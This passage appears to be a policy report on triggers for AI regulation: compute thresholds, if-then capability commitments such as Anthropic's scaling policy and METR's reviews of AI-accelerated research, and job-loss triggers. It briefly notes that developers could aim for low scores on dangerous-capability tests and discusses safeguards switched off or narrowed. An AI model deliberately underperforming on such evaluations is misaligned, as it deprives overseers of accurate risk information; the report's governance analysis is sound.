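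A company near the threshold might plausibly limit its training compute to avoid regulation, but one competing to build the best model would lose far more by stopping there than it would spend on compliance. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn dispute which measure a law should use, but they accept that it needs a clear criterion, since a test with several qualitative parts would leave developers unsure whether it applied to them.

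Defenders such as Heim reply that compute only has to be a first filter before evaluation. He prefers compute to benchmark scores partly because benchmarks go out of date quickly. *Beyond Training* also sees compute as a screening tool, but adds that screening does not govern what happens after training.

The first-filter argument is strong for false alarms, because evaluation can clear a harmless model, but much weaker for misses, because nobody is required to evaluate a model that the filter has let through. The EU partly remedies this by allowing the Commission to designate models below the threshold. Under California's definition, a model below 10^26 is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic, which supported the California law, called the number an acceptable starting point but acknowledged that it might not cover some powerful models.

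A first filter should therefore have a low threshold and light duties. A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI, in effect since January 2025, works roughly this way. It requires investors to notify the government of certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^23 operations, and prohibits certain deals only above 10^25, or 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological data.

### What could replace or supplement compute

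A legislature could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, since Epoch AI's median projection has only 11 new models in 2030 within a factor of ten of the largest run. But a relative threshold would fail in the same way as the look-back in Extended Benefits. As the largest runs grew, models that regulators had considered worth examining in 2026 would fall below the threshold two years later, even though their abilities had not changed. One company's enormous training run could also raise the threshold enough to exempt its competitors.

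As a measure of capability, spending on a training run has similar weaknesses to compute. In Epoch AI's example, New York's original $100 million cost condition would have covered a model that cost $202 million to train but missed one that cost $22 million and performed as well. Revenue is an even weaker guide, because a well-funded start-up may have none.

Lawmakers could instead regulate particular uses. Colorado's legislature did this in 2024 with a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or housing. Such a law can cover a simple scoring program that uses too little compute to meet a threshold, but it would not cover a general model that helps someone design a virus.

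Tests of ability come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 tests and 179 models into a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale. A law could cover every model within 0.55 points of the leader, or about a year's progress, however much compute its developer had used.

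A trigger based on a general capability score would have a good chance of catching an efficient open model, but a general score can hide a specialised skill. Anthropic's models, for example, did better on a programming test than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a test with images. Tests of specific dangerous abilities avoid this problem, but developers could still aim for low scores, and the results would still come only after training.

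The most promising supplement to a training compute threshold is to regulate the developer as well as the model. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. A trigger based on that total would have continued to cover OpenAI despite the smaller training run. It could also cover distilled models and models used only inside the company. It would miss a small company that modifies someone else's open model, so it would work best alongside a compute threshold and a power to designate individual models.

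### Who can change the number

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council object within three months. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission may add benchmarks and other indicators at the same time. There is no fixed date for a review, so the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

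The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons to change the threshold. Heim thinks hardware should not be on that list, because cheaper operations do not make a model trained with 10^25 of them more capable. That is right if the threshold is meant to represent a fixed level of capability. But if it is meant to identify the most advanced models, more efficient hardware is a good reason to raise it, because as computation gets cheaper, more models that are not among the most advanced will cross it.

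California's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027 whether the definition of a frontier model still fits technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards. The department can recommend a new threshold, but only the legislature can adopt it. New York's legislature dropped the conditions on cost and distillation from its criteria before they took effect.

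California's law states that models behind the frontier may pose a significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may be needed. If the department took this seriously, it would have to consider lowering the threshold, but developers will be able to argue for raising it as more models exceed 10^26 operations.

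## If-then commitments: triggers based on what an AI model can do

Training compute is only a rough guide to what an AI model can do, so some AI companies have made commitments that depend on a model's abilities instead. For example, if tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must have strong safeguards in place before customers can use the model.

Such an if-then commitment depends on what a model can do, which is a much more direct sign of danger than the amount of compute used. But abilities are harder to measure than compute, and the company that makes the commitment usually runs the tests, announces the result and can rewrite the rule. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had such a policy the longest. In May 2025 it tightened its safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it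 dropped its promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. In November it said it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research, but it was still working out what should follow.

### The form of the commitment

Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and delays release or further development until it does. Holden Karnofsky describes this general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

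Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to misuse it, but such a model would make it available to anyone with access. The capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is reached when the model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He assumes this person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

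If a model reaches the threshold, its developer must meet two conditions. The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Secure storage is necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when warning signs appeared.

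People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can accept the same rule, because it requires a developer to do little more than run tests until a model crosses the threshold, and to have safeguards in place once one does. The rule also gives a company's security staff a deadline, because they can forecast when a model will cross the threshold and work backwards from that date.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed criteria for choosing thresholds. Each threshold should address a plausible threat that might arise soon and that carries a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage or some real chance of more than $100 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to build, since a company can adopt easy ones immediately. An ability to commit fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first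 incidents. Of Karnofsky's six candidate thresholds, two concern weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns persuasion and one concerns automating AI research.

The weapons example has no rule for ending the safeguards, and a model does not lose an ability once it has gained it. But the danger also depends on what other people do. Karnofsky notes that strict enough controls on dangerous materials might make it infeasible to build a weapon even with expert advice. A drafter could let the safeguards end when independent experts confirm that such controls work.

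### Tests that reassure better than they warn

The most direct test would be to ask amateurs to build a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run that test. Karnofsky describes four kinds of test, from the most informative to the most practical.

| Test | What happens | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal experiment | Amateurs attempt the real task with the model's help, and a control group attempts it without | Far too dangerous to run |
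| Harmless substitute | Participants attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that can hurt nobody | Expensive and slow |
| Human expert in the model's place | Participants consult a real expert by chat, and testers turn the transcripts into questions for models | Shows where advice helps most, not what a given model can do |
| Question test | The model answers questions about biology or chemistry | Much easier than the real task |

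In 2024 most companies relied on question tests. Failing such a test is strong evidence that a model is safe, but passing is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose testers think there is an 8% chance that a new model could guide an amateur through the whole task. A model with that ability would pass the test 99% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. The chance drops to about 0.2% if the model fails, but rises only to about 13% if it passes.

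The score can also misstate what a model can do. Poor prompting or too few tools can lower the score, so the trigger may not fire when it should. A model that memorised similar questions during training may score too high and cause a false alarm.

Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could show that it lacked the dangerous ability, and the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has it. Cheaper tests could then check for skills that a model would need to pass a limit eval.

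Because practical tests are easier than the real task, a commitment can take effect when the tests show that the ability is close. Under Anthropic's first policy, the tests were supposed to give warning while the dangerous ability was still a sixfold increase in scale away. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that safety margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months.

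### Three companies' wording for the same danger

By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks with a threshold for help with weapons. Karnofsky's two papers quote them.

| Company | Threshold in 2024 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to the model substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | A named set of stronger safeguards, and a pause if they are not ready |
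| OpenAI | The model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" that lets anyone with basic training create a threat, or lets an expert develop a new one | No release if the risk is still "high" after safeguards, and no further development if it is "critical" |
| Google DeepMind | The model is "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats | Safeguards that the company chooses case by case |

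Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to Karnofsky's example because it describes who would use the model and for what. But two testers could disagree about what "significantly" means, and the framework did not say which safeguards would follow. If a model reached the warning level too early, the company would pause development or release, or add measures such as more precise tests. The rule therefore set when the company would make a decision, but not what it would decide. OpenAI set firmer consequences, but they depended on its own rating of the remaining risk.

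### May 2025: safeguards on an unclear result

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied in early 2025, the company could release or store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need still more. If the company was unsure whether a model was far enough below the thresholds, it therefore had to apply the stronger safeguards.

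Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and could not show that the model was far enough below the weapons threshold. The company activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which included stronger protection against theft. It also included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous content.

Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

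Acting on an unclear result was sensible. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the cut-off for acting is 10%, so a 13% chance is enough to justify classifiers. An unnecessary industry-wide pause would do far more harm than unnecessary classifiers. If that false alarm did a third as much harm as a miss, the cut-off would be 25%, and the same evidence would not justify a pause. This helps explain why Anthropic acted on its own models but found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for getting other companies to act.

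Anthropic's actions in May 2025 are the best evidence that if-then commitments can work. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop the classifiers, and it put them in place before it had proof of danger. But on 14 May, shortly before the safeguards took effect, it narrowed the security standard they had to meet. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state from the threats it covered, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but employees with access are one of the likelier sources of a leak of model weights.

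The safeguards also did not stay on everywhere. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the classifiers were missing from contractors' exchanges with the models for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. A commitment that sets when safeguards must start also needs someone to check regularly that they are still running.

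### February 2026: the promise to pause becomes a plan

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, before it reached the higher levels. It gave three reasons. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

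Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. The new policy instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The more demanding safeguards are now recommendations, and Anthropic states in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

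Anthropic publishes goals in place of binding requirements and grades its own progress. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around the company's weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months and must submit them to outside reviewers in some circumstances.

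Outsiders now learn more about Anthropic's risks than they did under the old policy, but the policy no longer contains a condition that obliges the company to stop. In an April 2026 revision, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Every company already had that freedom before if-then commitments existed.

### A threshold for faster AI research

The policy also sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. If models improve much faster than before, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them. Anthropic has changed this threshold several times.

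| Policy version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two levels: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research work, or it can dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems |
| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | As before, with the clarification that progress means the abilities of models, not the productivity of researchers |
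| July 2026 | A model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly due in substantial part to AI and likely to accelerate further |

Under the July version, Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. This avoids the look-back problem in Extended Benefits. If Anthropic compared each year with the one before, a permanent doubling of the rate would register only in the first year.

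The company had already found the threshold hard to judge. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

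The August 2026 report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, also wrote about the acceleration in its prospectus, and Zinner compared three versions of that document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had occurred in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". On 9 November, Anthropic had said in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the safety document concerns a single model, while the prospectus concerns the direction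 of the company's research.

Like "at high risk of" in the definition of a pandemic emergency, the words "observe or expect" allow a decision before the data are complete. This is useful here because a benchmark score shows faster research only after the research is finished. But an outsider can check an observation more easily than an expectation, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how large a speed-up it expected from them, or when.

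### What METR found

METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic before the announcement, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

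The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. The threshold requires AI to be a substantial cause of the acceleration, so that buying more chips does not trigger it. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

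Some of the evidence exists only inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, which someone looking only at released models could argue. An outside body that relied on public benchmarks would therefore have missed much of the acceleration.

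Readers cannot check the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a real concern when a threshold is meant to warn of an acceleration. METR had secured the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

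On the same day, METR published its assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also thought the public report understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

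Minnesota's benefits also depended on a tiny difference, but its insured unemployment rate came from a precise formula. A speed-up that might be 1.3 or 3 is too uncertain to compare with a threshold of 2 to two decimal places. "Less than 2" was true of the central estimate but gave readers the wrong impression. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold, so the problem was more how Anthropic presented the uncertainty than what it concluded. A better rule would require the company to publish its estimate with a range, and to act when the range includes the threshold.

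### Why a doubling is a late signal

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold by the time overall progress doubles. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and took no part in the assessment.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. If progress doubles to four units a year while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so research on methods has to go three times as fast.

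Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour (L) and experiments (E) matter equally, researchers find new methods at a rate proportional to √(L × E). To triple that rate with the same computing power, L has to rise ninefold. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times for this increase at the start of the acceleration. She thinks the figure must now be about ten, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic staff informally report that AI multiplies their work about twelvefold.

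The equal weighting is an assumption, and the required speed-up is larger if experiments matter more than labour and smaller if they matter less. But in any version of the model where computing power is a real constraint, researchers speed up well before total progress doubles. A threshold for researchers' productivity would have given an earlier warning, but Anthropic ruled out that reading in April 2026. It had a fair reason, since productivity figures come mostly from the kind of staff survey that METR had criticised. A drafter could use both measures, with the survey prompting a closer investigation and the measured rate of progress triggering the strongest safeguards.

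### Who certifies, who can change the rule and what a breach costs

Anthropic decides whether its own models have crossed a threshold. Outside reviewers can criticise the decision but cannot overturn it. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the company's public mission, has had the power to request outside reviews and to approve or reject the reviewers. This gives the reviewers some protection from the managers whose work they judge. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

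The company can also change the thresholds without outside approval. It issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it publishes each change with an explanation. In EU law, by contrast, the European Parliament or the member states can block a new compute threshold.

Until recently, a company that ignored its own framework risked only its reputation. In 2026, California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and which safeguards they apply. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

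SB 53 thus makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still writes them. A developer that expects to miss its own threshold can weaken the framework first and explain why. The law may encourage vague commitments, because a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards is hard to break. A $1 million fine is also small for the largest developers. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, although a court case could hurt the company in other ways.

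The duty to comply may not cover every promise either. Anthropic says it meets the requirements of laws like SB 53 through documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a goal that appears only in its scaling policy could fall outside the duty. The audits that Illinois requires can check whether a developer followed its framework, but not whether its thresholds were good.

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for accelerated research, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". According to Zinner, Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording all critical development work, using AI to search those records for security threats and misconduct, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. These measures are useful, but none slows the research, so this is a soft trigger in the terms GAO uses for budget triggers.

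### Vague thresholds, moved lines and competitors

Critics can point out that most thresholds rest on words such as "significantly" or "substantially", and that better models have not made these thresholds easier to apply. METR's November 2026 update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

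Companies have also changed their rules just as the rules began to matter. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before having to meet it. Before it reached the capability levels at which a pause was most likely, it also dropped its promise to pause. Each change had a reason, but a company that has spent years and billions of dollars on a model will find reasons to relax a rule more easily than reasons to keep it, and no one outside the company has a vote on the change.

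The third weakness is competition. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. If so, its business plan depends on the acceleration that the threshold is meant as a warning of. Anthropic still announced that it had met the threshold, which counts against the suspicion that it would hide this. However, it did so in a document for investors, and US law punishes companies for leaving important risks out of such documents. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

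Defenders reply that nobody should have taken the policies as unbreakable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the February rewrite in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky had recommended such escape clauses in 2024, because a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may only give the careless one the lead. He also described the exercise as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the first tests and safeguards could look misguided within a year or two.

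This argument is a good defence of changing tests and thresholds. Nobody in 2023 knew how to measure how much a model could help someone build weapons, and a law passed then would probably have locked in a question-based test that every leading model now passes. The argument is a weaker defence of removing the consequence, because uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a reason to define the threshold better, and Anthropic's decision not to promise a pause rests mainly on what its competitors might do.

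Escape clauses make that problem worse as the number of developers grows. If each of five companies independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five do is 59%. In the other 41% of cases, at least one company breaks its promise and gives the rest a reason to drop theirs.

Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments were unlikely to keep risks low and that governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. He thought lawmakers might be able to build on tested commitments in about two years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation. The state laws passed so far require large developers to publish their thresholds and follow them, but let each company decide where a threshold lies and whether crossing it means stopping.

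## Proposed triggers for job losses caused by AI

The AI triggers described so far depend on how much compute a developer uses or on what its model can do. In 2026 several US politicians proposed triggers that depend on what happens to workers. If AI displaced enough workers, support for them would start or grow without a new vote in Congress.

The figures for November 2026 show how hard it is to choose the indicator for a trigger. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to the labour force shrinking by about 178,000 people. A trigger based on the unemployment rate would therefore have been further from activating, even though the economy lost jobs.

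### What the proposals would do

While running for Congress, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, proposed an "AI Dividend" that would pay Americans if AI greatly reduced employment. The money would come from a tax on AI use, public stakes in leading AI companies and changes to the tax code, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* compares the plan to fire insurance and lists three signals, any of which could trigger it.

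U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill of 6 August by Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues, would tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. It uses a numerical indicator, which PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* identifies as U-4. This official rate counts the unemployed and "discouraged workers", who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them.

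Senator Brian Schatz was planning a broader measure, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). It would require regulators and federal grant and loan programmes to prioritise employment if unemployment stayed high for two quarters.

| Proposal | Indicator and threshold | Consequence | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores's AI Dividend | A sustained fall in labour force participation, "wage compression in affected sectors", or fast AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth | Payments to the public | Partly |
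| Casar's bill | U-4 above 5.0% | Tax rates on AI rise from 2% of token value and 3% of sales, which gives the jobs programme more money | No |
| Schatz's planned bill | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Federal agencies put employment first | No |

The bill from Senators Wyden and Bennet, with its version of the Sahm rule, doesn't ask about the cause either.

The heads of two AI companies have supported sharing the gains from AI. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Senator Bernie Sanders that the public should own part of AI companies. These ideas cover where the money would come from, but a trigger would still have to determine when people receive it. Neither company answered when Osmonbekov asked whether it supported the bills.

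Bores's signals would need numerical thresholds before they could work automatically, and "wage compression" would also need a definition. Economists usually use the term for a shrinking gap between high and low pay, which can happen because low pay is rising. A law meant for displaced workers would have to refer to falling pay instead.

Schatz's threshold is precise but slow. Unemployment passed 5.5% in April 2020, so his condition would not have held until the end of September.

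### How Casar's tax would work

Casar's tax would apply even at full employment. A company would pay 2% of the value of the tokens its models processed or 3% of its sales of AI services, whichever was larger. A company with tokens worth $10 billion and sales of $8 billion would owe $240 million. If U-4 rose above 5%, both rates would rise by a formula. Because the threshold affects only the rates, a change of a tenth of a point could not end anyone's support outright, as it did in Minnesota. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

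The starting tax rates would pay for few jobs. Suppose the companies' taxable sales come to $200 billion a year and each job costs $75,000, including the health cover and paid leave that the bill requires. A 3% tax would raise $6 billion, enough for 80,000 jobs. Paying for 1.5 million jobs would take $112.5 billion, or 56% of sales. The programme could fund enough jobs during mass unemployment only if the formula raised the rates steeply or AI sales grew many times over.

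A large programme would also lower U-4, the indicator that sets its tax, because the people it employs would no longer count as unemployed. If it hired 3 million people out of a labour force of about 170 million, U-4 would fall by about 1.8 points, and the tax that pays their wages would fall too. The insured unemployment rate has a similar flaw because it leaves out people on extended benefits. Casar could avoid the problem in his programme by counting its workers as unemployed when setting the tax rate.

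The computer scientist Serena Booth defends the tax in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), published by Rep. Greg Casar's office, arguing that it will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. That is true only if AI also sells badly, because a company whose software helps nurses without replacing any would still pay tax on its sales. Casar wants the tax to change behaviour as well as raise money, and wrote in The American Prospect that it should slow job losses.

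### Proving that AI is the cause

A trigger that applies only to AI job losses needs a certifying body that can tell them apart from other job losses. No US agency can do this yet. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, Monroe (2026) reviewed the federal sources and found that they cannot show conclusively whether AI is changing the labour market.

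The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, but only as a yes-or-no question. It also holds records of who works for which employer. Nobody has linked these records to the survey answers, so researchers cannot check whether businesses that adopted AI then employed fewer people. The employment records also arrive four to six months late and give a worker's industry but not their occupation.

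Congress could instead require employers to report job losses caused by AI. Employers with at least 100 employees must already give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* describes a bill that would make them state in the notice when AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate its share of the job losses. Another bill, from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related job cuts every quarter, according to FedScoop.

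Even if employers answer honestly, the official count of AI layoffs could be badly wrong. Suppose one translation agency starts using AI, halves its prices and hires ten people to serve new customers. A rival without AI loses those customers and lays off 40 translators. The first agency reports no AI layoffs, and the second attributes its layoffs to lost customers. The official count is therefore zero, although AI has caused a net loss of 30 jobs.

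Employers' answers would also change once money depended on them. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* observes that employers already blame AI for layoffs whether or not the evidence supports it. If blaming AI led to a tax, they would have a reason to blame something else. One provision of Casar's bill has this weakness. A company that runs an open-weight model itself owes the tax only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, so it could claim that it uses the model to improve service instead.

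During the pandemic, the United States tried a test of cause by requiring a COVID-19-related reason for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA). Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, reports that several states asked for the reason only on the first claim. In the autumn of 2020 the Department of Labor told these states they needed a reason for every week, so they had to go back and ask everyone who had received PUA that year. They had to treat people who didn't reply as overpaid, even if the request had never reached them.

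The best argument against making claimants prove that they lost their jobs because of AI is that they often can't know. Most people knew whether a lockdown had closed their workplace, but a copywriter who gets fewer commissions usually can't tell whether the clients switched to AI, cut their budgets or found someone cheaper.

The strongest reason to consider the cause of job losses is that it may affect what workers need. After an ordinary recession, many employers hire again for the same kind of work, so extra weeks of benefits can be enough. If AI has permanently replaced an occupation, its workers need a different one. But a law could distinguish the two cases by how long hiring stays low. If hiring in an occupation has not recovered after two years, its former workers could qualify for retraining or a public job, whatever the cause.

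Casar's bill mostly takes the more workable approach, which is to make AI companies pay an amount that depends on unemployment. They would then pay more even in a recession they did not cause. They could fairly object, but the people out of work would need jobs just as much as if AI had caused the recession.

### People whom nobody hires

Both main unemployment indicators work best when employers lay people off. Unemployment benefits usually require enough earnings over about a year, so a graduate who never finds a first job can't claim them. The survey-based rate includes that graduate only while they are looking for work.

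In a hypothetical state, 30,000 people retire each year and 30,000 young people normally replace them. One year, employers give the retirees' work to AI and hire nobody. The table shows the case where insurance covers every job.

| | Before | After, if all 30,000 look for work | After, if 20,000 of them go back to studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with jobs | 1,000,000 | 970,000 | 970,000 |
| Unemployed people | 40,000 | 70,000 | 50,000 |
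| People claiming benefits | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Insured unemployment rate | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Survey-based unemployment rate | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The state has lost 3% of its jobs, but the loss does not appear in the claims data. The survey's unemployment rate crosses Casar's 5% threshold if the young people keep looking for work, but stays just below it if most of them go back to studying. Using U-4, which also counts discouraged workers, would make no difference here, because people who are studying and don't want a job aren't discouraged workers.

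The United States may be going through something similar. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds training, estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would imply, or about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

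Equitable Growth reports that unemployment claims did not increase in 2026 as unemployment rose. Evermore puts new claims at about 211,000 a week, roughly the same as just before the pandemic. A drop in hiring would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Researchers cited by Equitable Growth attribute it to differences in state rules, and a federal survey reported in 2022 that almost three-quarters of the unemployed people who might have qualified for benefits did not apply.

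Some displaced people may also be working for themselves. The economist Palagashvili told a Senate committee that solo self-employment has grown disproportionately since early 2024 in occupations exposed to AI. She said the pattern does not establish that AI caused the growth. A former employee who finds two days of freelance work a week counts as employed in the survey and often can't claim benefits.

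The 1.5 million figure is good evidence that hiring can weaken without a rise in claims, but much weaker evidence that AI is responsible. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had worked out how to use such tools. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the same objection to earlier studies of young workers. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Using a trend that begins in 2005 also means assuming that the supply of workers keeps growing as it did then.

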